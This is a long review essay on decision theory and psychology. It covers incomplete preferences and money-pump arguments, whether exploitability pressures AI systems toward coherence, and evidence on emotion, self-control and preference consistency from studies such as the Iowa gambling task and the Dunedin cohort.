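An agent can have clear preferences between some options and none between others. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that such gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to allow for them. One example is a woman who is torn between music and law, and who would still be torn if one of them came with an extra £100.

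Her incomplete preferences seem to expose her to a loss. Let A be a job in an orchestra, A+ the same job with a £100 bonus, and B a job in a law firm. She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose she is offered A+. She is free to exchange it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. She is then free to exchange B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up with A when she could have had A+.

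However, her preferences don't compel her to make these exchanges. Someone with circular preferences wants each new option more than the one he has, so he has a reason to complete the cycle. The woman merely has no objection to each exchange. She can avoid the loss by never taking something worse than an option she has already turned down, a rule the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in *There are no coherence theorems*. Once she has given up A+, this rule forbids her to take A, so she keeps B. She has no objection to that either, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

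The rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, she would have foreseen this and kept X, so at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. The rule matters only if Y is worse than X, in which case it requires her to take Z. She can't prefer Y to Z in that case, because she prefers X to Y and so by transitivity would prefer X to Z, but Z is not worse than X.

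The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published *Money-Pump Arguments* in 2022, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that remain. Once A+ is gone, the woman can't be irrational to take A instead of B, because she doesn't prefer B. But making both exchanges is irrational, so the first must be the mistake, and she should have kept A+. Gustafsson uses this result to construct another series of offers that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to accept a loss. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, though. To predict what a capable agent will do, it is enough to notice that remembering the £100 takes the woman almost no effort and stops her from losing it.

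Completeness also matters to the rest of the argument. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, assumes that preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must waste anything. However, Bales suspects that there is a successful exploitation argument for completeness when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he doesn't set one out. A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* thought that critics needed a more compelling argument against completeness itself.

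### Whether the gaps close

Some writers think that a capable agent would fill in its missing preferences, but John Wentworth once argued the opposite. He argued that an agent that won't swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, needn't be open to exploitation. He suggested thinking of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this view, arguing that the members can all do better by making a contract, which turns the committee into a single utility maximiser.

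In their example, John and David share a pizza and get three chances to trade it for another, with a random topping. They trade only if both of them prefer the new one. They value the toppings as follows:

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both of them value pepperoni one point higher than mushroom. But John will veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they can agree that John will give up his veto with one probability and David his with another. John's concession makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely, so they can choose the two probabilities to get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often,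 which they both prefer. If both concessions take effect, the pair has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, as in the example of the two careers. They acknowledge that John and David have to agree on which offers are likely, and have to think about the future when they make the contract even though they ignore it when they trade. A commenter pointed out that the argument also assumes many chances to trade and reversible trades. Those assumptions fail if the trade is one man's life for the other's, which neither would accept because each wants to live.

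In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the committee does badly only because it considers one trade at a time. It could instead compare whole sequences of trades, and reject any sequence if another is at least as good for both members and better for one. If John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can later trade anchovy for pepperoni, they will accept the anchovy now. They then get the benefit of the contract without completing their preferences.

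Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades they will be able to make, even if they think ahead. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. Suppose the woman has A, and thinks that if she exchanges it for B there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will then offer her A+. If she would accept that offer with probability p, then choosing B gives her

$$0.5p \text{ chance of } A^{+}, \qquad 1 - 0.5p \text{ chance of } B$$

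She can compare this gamble with A. If she prefers one of them, she takes it, and if she has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. If she doesn't know the offer might come, she may miss out on A+. But this is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and if she never finds out what she missed, it can't give her a reason to change her preferences.

Thornley accepts that a designer who can foresee the offers might sometimes benefit from completing an agent's preferences in advance, but only if the designer expects some offers more than others. Suppose the designer thinks the agent is equally likely to face a situation in which choosing A is a mistake and one in which choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. Giving the agent a preference between A and B therefore wouldn't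 make a mistake less likely.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result about an agent that discards any available plan it considers worse than another and chooses freely among the rest, except that it never chooses a plan worse than one it could have had earlier. If its preferences contain no cycles, such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences.

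Wentworth replied that, once such an agent has chosen a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen had already considered a similar worry, using the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose the hay arbitrarily and could equally well have chosen the water. Petersen also considers agents that meet unforeseen options. They may sometimes have to choose one option over another without preferring it, but however many decisions they make, there will always be some options they can only choose between arbitrarily.

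This disagreement matters to AI safety researchers because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. A system that picks a plan arbitrarily and then defends it against interference wouldn't be much use for that purpose. The disagreement matters less for competence, since both Petersen's agent and one with complete preferences avoid the loss.

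The administrator in Yudkowsky's example of two hospital wards could avoid the needless deaths of four old people even if he had no settled view about how a child's life compares with an old person's. He would have to plan for both wards together, or at least remember the first decision when making the second. His choices would imply some exchange rate between children and old people, so to that extent Wentworth is right that he would look like someone with complete preferences. But he wouldn't need to have the exchange rate beforehand. An agent can therefore make up for some gaps in its preferences by coordinating its choices over time.

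### How much it is worth to be unexploitable

Even if inconsistent preferences always leave an agent open to exploitation, removing them all may not be worthwhile. Bales argues that complete immunity to exploitation has fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than people assume, so highly capable AI systems probably won't have it.

One reason is that hypothetical exploitation does no harm. A trader who knows the agent's preferences must still have the means to exploit them. If the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, the trader needs to have some of it. Most exploitation also doesn't depend on incoherent preferences. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, investors profit from understanding the market better than others do, and countries threaten force. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms is still vulnerable to all of these, so someone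 who can't exploit its preferences can exploit it in another way.

Bales makes a similar point about continuity, the one axiom that no sure-loss argument supports. An agent might violate continuity because it cares infinitely about preventing some kind of suffering. A fraudster could then promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100. But since the fraudster might be lying, the agent could probably find a better way to spend the £100 on such benefits.

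Becoming immune to exploitation also takes effort that could go elsewhere. Developers who want to protect an AI system from losing money might do better to teach it about finance than to make its preferences more consistent. No real agent has enough computation to maximise expected utility exactly, unless it represents the world in a very simplified way. Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, even though companies face fierce competition. Democracies, too, may reverse their preferences when the government changes. He regards these examples as suggestive at best. They could mean that inconsistency does these institutions little harm, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

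Defenders of the exploitation arguments can reply that events may lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Bales grants this in a footnote. But this risk gives the agent a reason to fix only the inconsistencies that its circumstances are likely to expose. It would have a reason to fix all of them only if it faced adversaries who could seek out any weakness, and even then, fixing them all might not be worthwhile.

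Bales therefore finds a weaker version of the argument more plausible. As developers make AI systems more competent, the systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to encounter where exploitation is a serious risk. A system that deals mostly with people might avoid every form of exploitation that people can carry out, but remain inconsistent in ways that no person could exploit.

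The health authority that puts two different prices on a life saves fewer lives than it could with the same budget, even if no one exploits it. If it wants to save lives, none of these objections gives it a reason to keep using both prices. It has much less reason to worry about cyclic preferences among options it will never have to choose between.

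## The claim that emotions and reflexes add little to human achievement

Human beings look like a counterexample to the claim that competence requires coherence. A surgeon may transplant a kidney in the morning, lose his temper with a porter at noon, and in the evening eat cake he had resolved to avoid. People with similar inconsistencies built the hospital where he works. If people this inconsistent can achieve so much, consistency seems to matter less than the arguments from loss imply.

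### The argument from the visible parts

One reply is that the surgeon's lapses, the temper and the cake, are the most visible part of him but added nothing to the transplant. The transplant resulted from a long chain of means-end reasoning. He and his colleagues matched the donor's tissue to the patient's, kept the kidney cold on its journey and joined the blood vessels before it spoiled. Each step prepared for the next, and the team hardly ever undid its own work. On this view, people achieve things with a fairly coherent part of themselves, and the rest mostly gets in the way. Human achievement would then support the link between competence and coherence.

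This argument is a reconstruction, because people who hold parts of it tend to leave steps unstated. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005) report the popular version in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*: "Many people say that emotion can only cloud the mind". Antoine Bechara, a neurologist, comes close to this view himself in Stanford Graduate School of Business's article *Baba Shiv*, where he suggests that successful stock-market investors might be called "functional psychopaths", who either control their emotions better than others or feel them less. His colleague Baba Shiv thinks many chief executives and top lawyers may share the trait.

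In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada divides the mind into a deliberative system, which turns reasons and judgments into desires to act, and an emotional system, which does the same with emotions, drives and cravings. Only the deliberative system can hold a desire back. If Sally wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else, but judges that she had better not have it, her judgment can start a process that blocks the desire for as long as the pie is there. Someone who thinks the emotional system achieves little could use this division to distinguish the two parts of the mind, though Sripada doesn't make that claim himself.

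But the argument so far doesn't show that the visible parts are unimportant. A feeling could be useful every day and still be noticed only when it fails. For example, we notice fear when it makes a driver freeze at a junction, but not when it makes her slow down before a bend, because the drive is then uneventful.

Two tests are more reliable than first impressions for judging how much a part of a person, such as emotion, adds to achievement. The removal test is whether achievement would fall without that part. The difference test is whether high achievers differ from other people in planning and self-control, or in what they feel and how strongly. If the claim is right, losing emotion should do people little harm or even help them, and high achievers should stand out for their planning. The tests can give different results for the same part. For example, a shopkeeper needs a working heart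 to sell anything, but differences between hearts don't explain why some shopkeepers get rich.

### What happens when emotion is missing

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from an investment game in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005). The players were 15 patients with damage to brain areas that process emotion, 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 19 healthy people. Each player received $20 in play money, exchangeable for a gift certificate, and decided 20 times whether to invest a dollar. Players kept the dollar if they declined. If they invested, they handed it over and the experimenter tossed a coin, which paid $2.50 on tails and nothing on heads.

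An invested dollar therefore returns 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25 on average. A player who invests every time finishes with $25 on average, and has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20, the amount a player who never invests ends up with.

| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
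| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Sum to expect at that rate of investing | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |

The last row is the starting $20 plus an average gain of 25 cents per investment. The patients with emotional damage chose better than the healthy players, but their choices were worth only about $1.30 more on average, and luck in the coin tosses accounted for the rest of the $2.90 gap. The other patients were unlucky, since they invested slightly more often than the healthy players and still finished with less. The decisions are better evidence than the winnings, for the same reason that Legg and Hutter score an agent by its expected reward.

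All three groups began by investing in most rounds. The healthy players then grew cautious, especially after a loss, although the odds were the same on every toss. Economists call this pattern myopic loss aversion: people who look at gambles one at a time turn down good ones because losses hurt. Most people, for example, will refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara give a reason to doubt that poor arithmetic explains the result. A player who wrongly subtracted the stake from the prize, but forgot that declining also has a value of $1, would think each investment worth 75 cents and so would have invested too little from the start. But the median healthy player invested in 80 per cent of the first five rounds, 60 per cent of the next five and 40 per cent after that. The groups also had similar IQs and years of schooling.

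In this game, people with less emotion were both more consistent and better at getting what they were playing for. That is far from enough to establish the claim, because the game was very simple. The experimenters set the goal, announced the odds and offered the same two options twenty times, so once a player had compared $1.25 with $1, there was nothing left to plan. The seven patients with damage elsewhere had injuries in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that neuroscientists usually associate with planning and working memory, yet they invested about as often as healthy people. Concluding from the game that emotion adds little to human achievement would be as rash as concluding from these seven patients that planning does.

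The same patients also do badly in a card-gambling task in which players must discover the odds for themselves. *Taking gambles at face value* suggests that both results may occur because these patients don't feel the sting of a loss. This helps them when a loss is only bad luck but harms them when it is a warning. Shiv and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out when emotions are useful. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* goes further and calls emotions necessary for sound financial decisions. An editorial, *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, reports a more complex trading simulation in which Hinvest and colleagues measured players' emotional arousal through the skin. Whether arousal helped or harmed their trading depended on how the market behaved.

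The sister study shows that people can do well in the game but badly in life. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara gave the game to 32 people who were completing treatment for dependence on alcohol, cocaine or methamphetamine. These players invested in 80.9 per cent of rounds and finished with $27.20 on average. (The healthy players' results are identical in both papers, so the sister study probably doesn't provide an independent check on them.) Yet people with such dependence often choose an immediate reward at the risk of losing their job, home and family. In Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?*, Loewenstein makes the same point about the brain-damaged players, saying that the stock market rewards people for taking risks but that the same readiness can be disastrous elsewhere.

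Removing a capacity to see what it contributed also has limits as a method. Most of the patients had lost brain tissue to strokes, tumour surgery or infection, probably as adults, and they kept whatever their emotions had already helped them learn. Shiv and colleagues retell the story of one patient who drove calmly across an icy patch, remembering not to brake, while other drivers braked in panic and skidded. Fear would have harmed him at that moment, but the story doesn't show whether fear had ever helped him to remember such things. Removal also can't divide the credit between parts that depend on each other. If a person needs both feeling and planning to hold down a job, he will lose the job if he loses either one, and it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

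### Self-control and success in life

Studies that compare ordinary people don't rely on brain damage, and they can cover much more of life than a coin game. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011) used a study of 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. Researchers, parents, teachers and the children themselves rated each child's self-control at several ages up to 11. When the participants were 32, the team assessed the health, finances and criminal records of 96 per cent of those still alive.

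Jarrett (2011), in *Childhood self-control linked with multiple outcomes at age 32*, reports that the less self-control people had shown as children, the worse they were doing at 32. Of the fifth with the least self-control, 43 per cent had a criminal record, against 13 per cent of the fifth with the most. For serious health problems, the figures were 27 and 11 per cent. Even children with above-average self-control did worse than those who had more, and the pattern held after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class.

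According to Duke University's summary of the study (2011), children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, leave school without qualifications or have an unplanned baby as teenagers, and these events explain some of their later trouble. But those who avoided all three still did worse than children with more self-control. The team also compared 500 pairs of non-identical British twins and found that the twin with less self-control at five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at 12. Twins share a home, which rules out many other explanations, although non-identical twins still differ in their genes.

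These results favour the view that planning and restraint set successful people apart. In *Childhood self-control forecasts the pace of midlife aging*, Richmond-Rakerd, Caspi and colleagues (2021) assessed the same people at 45, including how well they had prepared financially for old age. Children one standard deviation above average in self-control were later, on average, 0.32 standard deviations above average in financial preparation, or 0.18 after the researchers adjusted for IQ and social class. The link is real but modest, since the raw correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in financial preparation.

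*The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, an overview by the study's team, ranks childhood self-control above both IQ and social class as a predictor of adult health, wealth, crime and other outcomes. At age 45, however, childhood IQ correlated more strongly than self-control with slower ageing (0.40 against 0.34), preparedness for the health demands of old age (0.33 against 0.30) and financial preparedness (0.37 against 0.31). Self-control had the stronger correlation only for social life. These results don't undermine the case for means-end reasoning, since IQ tests measure reasoning, but a high IQ is a capability, and a person who has it can still work against himself.

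More seriously, the Dunedin ratings don't separate planning from feeling. The raters' descriptions of poor self-control include lack of persistence and acting before thinking, but also low tolerance of frustration, restlessness and impulsive aggression. Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues define self-control as control of one's "emotions, thoughts, and behaviors". A child could score badly because she can't think ahead, feels anger more strongly than others do, or can't calm herself down, and the difference test was supposed to distinguish these causes.

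The outcomes are also an imperfect measure of goal-directed competence. Most people want to stay healthy, solvent and out of prison, so these outcomes are reasonable to track, but they don't measure whether someone achieved his own particular goals. A painter who gave up a salary for his work would count as a financial failure even if he achieved what he set out to do.

### What a marshmallow measures

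Psychologists have also used a simpler test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. It looks like a purer case of preferring a later goal to a present impulse. In 1990 Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported strong correlations between how long preschool children waited and how well they did as adolescents.

Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, found a much weaker link between how long children waited and their later achievement than the original research had. They concentrated on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age 4 was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15, half the size of the original link. Controlling for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment reduced the association by a further two thirds. Most of the difference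 in achievement was between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and those who couldn't. If the test measured a capacity for pursuing distant goals, one would expect differences in waiting time beyond 20 seconds to matter as well.

*Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* responded with a preplanned reanalysis that used the original studies' approach and found significant links for three of five outcomes. The interpretation depends heavily on which factors researchers should adjust for. If self-control helps small children learn, adjusting for early ability hides part of its effect. But if bright children simply find waiting easier, the effects of ability will look like effects of patience unless researchers adjust for it. A single test at age 4 can't distinguish these cases. Family background matters in a similar way. Ng‐Knight and Schoon (2016), in *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic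 Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control*, studied 18,552 British children and found that several kinds of disadvantage, including low parental education, were each independently associated with children's self-control.

The marshmallow test also predicts adult outcomes poorly. In *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes*, Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 people who had taken the test at age four and a half. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with educational attainment at age 26, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, and almost no links with adult outcomes remained after adjustment for other factors. When the children in Mischel's own research had reached their forties, a team that included him found that their waiting times did not predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, smoking and procrastination, according to UCLA Anderson Review's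 *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers*.

These findings don't overturn the Dunedin results, which rest on many ratings by several people over most of a childhood and so sample a child's habits much better than a single marshmallow test does. But the findings do remove the evidence that looked most specific. Watts and colleagues describe self-control as an umbrella term that covers delay of gratification, impulsivity, conscientiousness and several other traits. A broad bundle of such traits predicts success, but the part that most resembles choosing a later reward over a present one predicts rather little by itself.

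Children may also have good reasons not to wait. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited 734 seconds on average out of a possible 900. Children who had first seen commitments broken waited only 535 seconds in one version of the experiment and 394 in another. Waiting for a second marshmallow makes sense only if it is likely to arrive, so a child who doubts this and eats the first one may be reasoning well from means to ends, yet still be scored as lacking self-control.

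She may also want different things. *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification* reports that children who cared more about their own success, and less about security and tradition, tended to delay more. So part of what looks like skill in pursuing a goal is a difference in children's goals. A child can use means-end reasoning to work out how to get two marshmallows, but the desire for two has to come from something else, which may well be feeling. The investment game hid this contribution because the experimenters told everyone to treat the money as real and value it accordingly.

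### Feeling inside self-control

Several accounts of how people resist temptation suggest that emotion can help with self-control, which the argument from the visible parts treats as reason restraining emotion. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* describes one by the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, in which Frog and Toad want to eat cookies but also want to be healthy. They refrain because they think of the cookies as unappealing lumps of fat. In an example from Alfred Mele, Ian is watching television when he ought to be painting a shed. He orders himself to get up because, for a moment, he pictures his wife's surprise at the freshly painted shed. Kennett, Smith and Mele didn't set out to defend emotion, but Frog and Toad's restraint draws on something close to disgust, and Ian is moved by the prospect of pleasing someone he loves.

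*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* argues that Sripada's account lacks a necessary component, a rule for which system wins when the two disagree. The paper proposes that the strongest desire always wins, whichever system it comes from. On this view, Sally can't simply overrule her desire for pie while it is her strongest. But she can use her knowledge of how she works to make sure that another desire is stronger when the time comes, perhaps by arranging to have dinner with a friend who is also on a diet (an example that isn't from the paper). If this is right, planning achieves self-control by using feelings, and couldn't achieve it without them.

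Developmental psychologists also link self-control to emotion. *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification* notes that they often class delayed gratification as a "hot" function, involving emotion regulation, and cites evidence that people in a bad mood seek immediate rewards to make themselves feel better. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* treats self-control as a basic component of temperament, alongside a child's readiness to show joy or fear. This doesn't prove that self-control depends on emotion, but anyone citing the Dunedin results as evidence that reason matters more than feeling would first need to show which of the two the ratings measured.

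### Which part counts as the coherent one

A defender of the claim could reply that the fear that slows a driver before a bend belongs to the coherent part of her, because it serves her goal of getting home, and that Ian's wish to please his wife belongs to the coherent part of him for the same reason. Only feelings that interfere with a person's goals would then belong to the incoherent part. This reply makes the claim circular. If "the coherent part" means whatever helps a person achieve things, the claim is true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it.

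To avoid this, the defender has to say what belongs to each part before looking at what it contributes. The definition of means-end reasoning is good enough for this because it requires a prediction, which excludes a jolt of fear that moves the driver's foot before she has predicted anything, however useful the jolt. On that definition, the claim could be false. The evidence for it is also weaker than it first appears. The investment game shows only that emotion can spoil an easy decision, and the self-control studies show only that a mixture of planning and feeling is associated with a better life.

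Even if emotion contributed nothing, it would still be doubtful that the reasoning part of a person is fairly coherent, as the argument assumes. The evidence offered is that each chain of reasoning is internally consistent. But someone can plan a strict diet on Sunday and on Wednesday plan an elaborate birthday dinner for herself with equal skill. Both plans are competent, but each undermines the other. Good means-end reasoning coordinates the steps within each plan, but it doesn't by itself make the goals of her different plans consistent.

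## The claim that emotions, habits and reflexes do part of the work

Psychologists who defend emotions and automatic responses often start from jobs that planning can't do, or can't do in time. Someone who has planned a diet and a birthday dinner equally well still has to choose which plan to follow tonight. She can't choose by means-end reasoning, because each plan starts from a different goal. And if the kitchen catches fire, something has to make her drop both plans faster than she could reason about it.

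### Interrupting a train of thought

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave an early version of the argument. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he assumes that the mind works serially, doing only a few things at once. His reason was that if two parts of a mind run side by side and use each other's results, each has to keep track of how old those results are. The more often they interact, the more exact the timing has to be, and whatever controls the timing will itself be serial.

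A serial mind can still have many goals. It can queue them, or look for one action that meets several conditions at once. In Simon's example, a gentleman wants to satisfy his hunger, but he also wants to eat roast beef that he has paid for, with a knife and fork, in a dinner jacket. Simon sees no need to single out one of these as the real goal. The mind also needs rules for stopping, so that no goal takes up all its time. It can stop working on a goal when it has succeeded, the result is good enough, it has spent too long, or everything it tried has failed.

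A queue works if meeting the agent's needs takes a small part of its time and those needs arise well before they become critical. Hunger usually meets these conditions, but traffic doesn't. If a pedestrian is deciding what to cook and a car is two seconds away, a queue would keep her from responding to the car until she had finished deciding. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system, which has to monitor for urgent needs more or less continuously and be able to suspend the current goal. Sudden events, bodily needs and worrying memories can all trigger it. He thinks that much of what we call emotion comes from this system. It replaces one goal with another and usually rouses the body, and the person feels the change.

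Interruption often leads to well-organised behaviour, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. It becomes harmful when the trigger is so intense and persistent that it also keeps interrupting the response. Practice reduces the need for interruption. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time. If Simon is right, emotion contributes most when events are unfamiliar and fast, unlike the tosses in the investment game.

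Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) belong to the same tradition, which traces emotions to interruptions and to discrepancies among a person's many goals. The argument counts against the claim that competence requires a single purpose. In the problem-solving programs of Simon's day, every step served one top-level goal, and he thought people differed from them in just this respect. The argument doesn't count against the need for coordination, since the interrupt allows one goal to give way to another in time. Nor does it show that the interrupt has to involve feeling, since a smoke alarm can interrupt what people are doing without feeling anything.

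### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Many of them did well on tests of intelligence and memory but made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. One of them was the patient who drove calmly over ice. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls offering this man two dates for his next appointment. The man could reason well about the dates, but he didn't recognize that the choice was too minor for long deliberation, and he spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, he agreed at once.

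Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain such cases. When an action turns out well or badly, the body responds, and the brain learns to link that response to the action. When a similar option comes up later, the response or a trace of it returns and marks the option as promising or dangerous. This leaves fewer options to reason about. A person who lacks these markers can list the consequences of every option and still not feel drawn to any of them.

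Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. A player receives a $2,000 loan in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how the decks differ, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per card | $100 | $50 |
| Total penalties in ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
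| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

A player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan, while one who stuck to C and D would gain $2,500. A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players sampled all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept returning to A and B.

The review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* lists three explanations that the original experimenters considered. The patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, insensitive to penalties, or insensitive to future consequences. To test these explanations, the experimenters reversed the game so that penalties came immediately and rewards came later. The good decks now had bigger penalties but also bigger rewards. If the patients craved rewards or ignored penalties, they should have chosen the good decks. They still preferred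 the bad ones, which suggests that they were neglecting the future.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group also measured sweating, which shows bodily arousal, and paused the game at intervals to ask players what they understood. Healthy players began to sweat when about to pick from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating. Three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever working out how the game was built, while three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly.

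Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players were choosing well without knowing why. They thought the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their alternative, which asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and estimate the deck's average result. Healthy players identified the better decks more reliably in their answers to these questions than in their choices. If players already know which decks are better when they choose, their choices don't require an unconscious bodily signal.

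Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this study had tested no patients and measured no bodily responses. They also thought a gap between knowing and doing supported their view, because the hypothesis is about what turns knowledge into action. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

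In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded players' sweating during the Iowa Gambling Task and questioned them after every ten cards. Players learned to choose well after they acquired the relevant knowledge, and the learning didn't depend on a bodily response that distinguished good decks from bad. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises another objection to Damasio's view that bodily responses guide decisions. On his account, the brain has already evaluated an event before the body responds to it, which makes it unclear what the bodily response adds.

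These criticisms weaken the claim that feelings guide healthy people to the good decks before they know which decks are good. They don't explain why some patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad. But those patients may have liked risk or been unable to give up decks that had looked best at the start, so the task alone can't show that they lacked feelings of value.

*Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* reports a cleaner test. People with ventromedial damage learned which actions produced which foods, and then ate one of the foods until they were full of it. They kept choosing the action that produced that food, even though their ratings of its pleasantness had fallen normally. They knew what each action produced and could judge how much they would enjoy the food, but they didn't use that judgment when they chose. The damage left habits intact but impaired means-end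 reasoning. Since many researchers associate the damaged area with emotion, emotion and planning are hard to separate in this part of the brain.

### A common scale for preferences

If a brain area involved in feeling helps people compare options, damage to it should make their preferences less consistent. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2007 with simple choices between famous people, colours and foods. People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe were more likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. The choices involved no risk, delay or learning, so the result is easier to interpret than one from the gambling task.

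Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a stricter test that economists apply to shoppers. If a woman buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the first at least as much. If she then buys the second on a day when the first is cheaper, no fixed set of values can explain both purchases. The test also counts contradictions that appear only across a chain of purchases. People with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves in these ways more often than others when choosing between real foods.

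*Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) reports a larger experiment that tested whether patients with this damage are simply careless. Fifteen people with ventromedial damage, 8 with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people chose between fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. They also judged which of two lines was longer, which of two men was older and which of two patches was closer to pure blue. The ventromedial patients were more erratic than the others in their preferences, but not significantly worse at the perceptual judgments. They also took about as long to decide as healthy people.

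Each category in this experiment contained 12 items and therefore 66 pairs. Someone who stored a separate answer for every pair would need 66 answers, and some of them could form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who gave each item a value on one scale would need only 12 values, and preferences based on those values could not form a circle. Many neuroscientists think that activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe provides such a scale, a "common currency" for comparing different kinds of good. If so, the brain systems involved in emotion supply part of what consistent preferences require, even though they can also disrupt that consistency, as in the examples of the cake and the lost temper.

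But a person can also choose in a circle because she keeps changing her mind. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated this from truly circular preferences by offering the same pairs 15 times. They assumed that a person always chooses according to some ranking without circles, but that the ranking may differ from one occasion to the next. If P is the share of occasions on which she chooses the first item of a pair over the second, then

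$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

Suppose she picks A over B on 80 per cent of occasions and B over C on 80 per cent. At least 60 per cent of her rankings must then include both preferences, and all of those put A above C, so she should pick A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. Someone with circular preferences would usually pick C over A.

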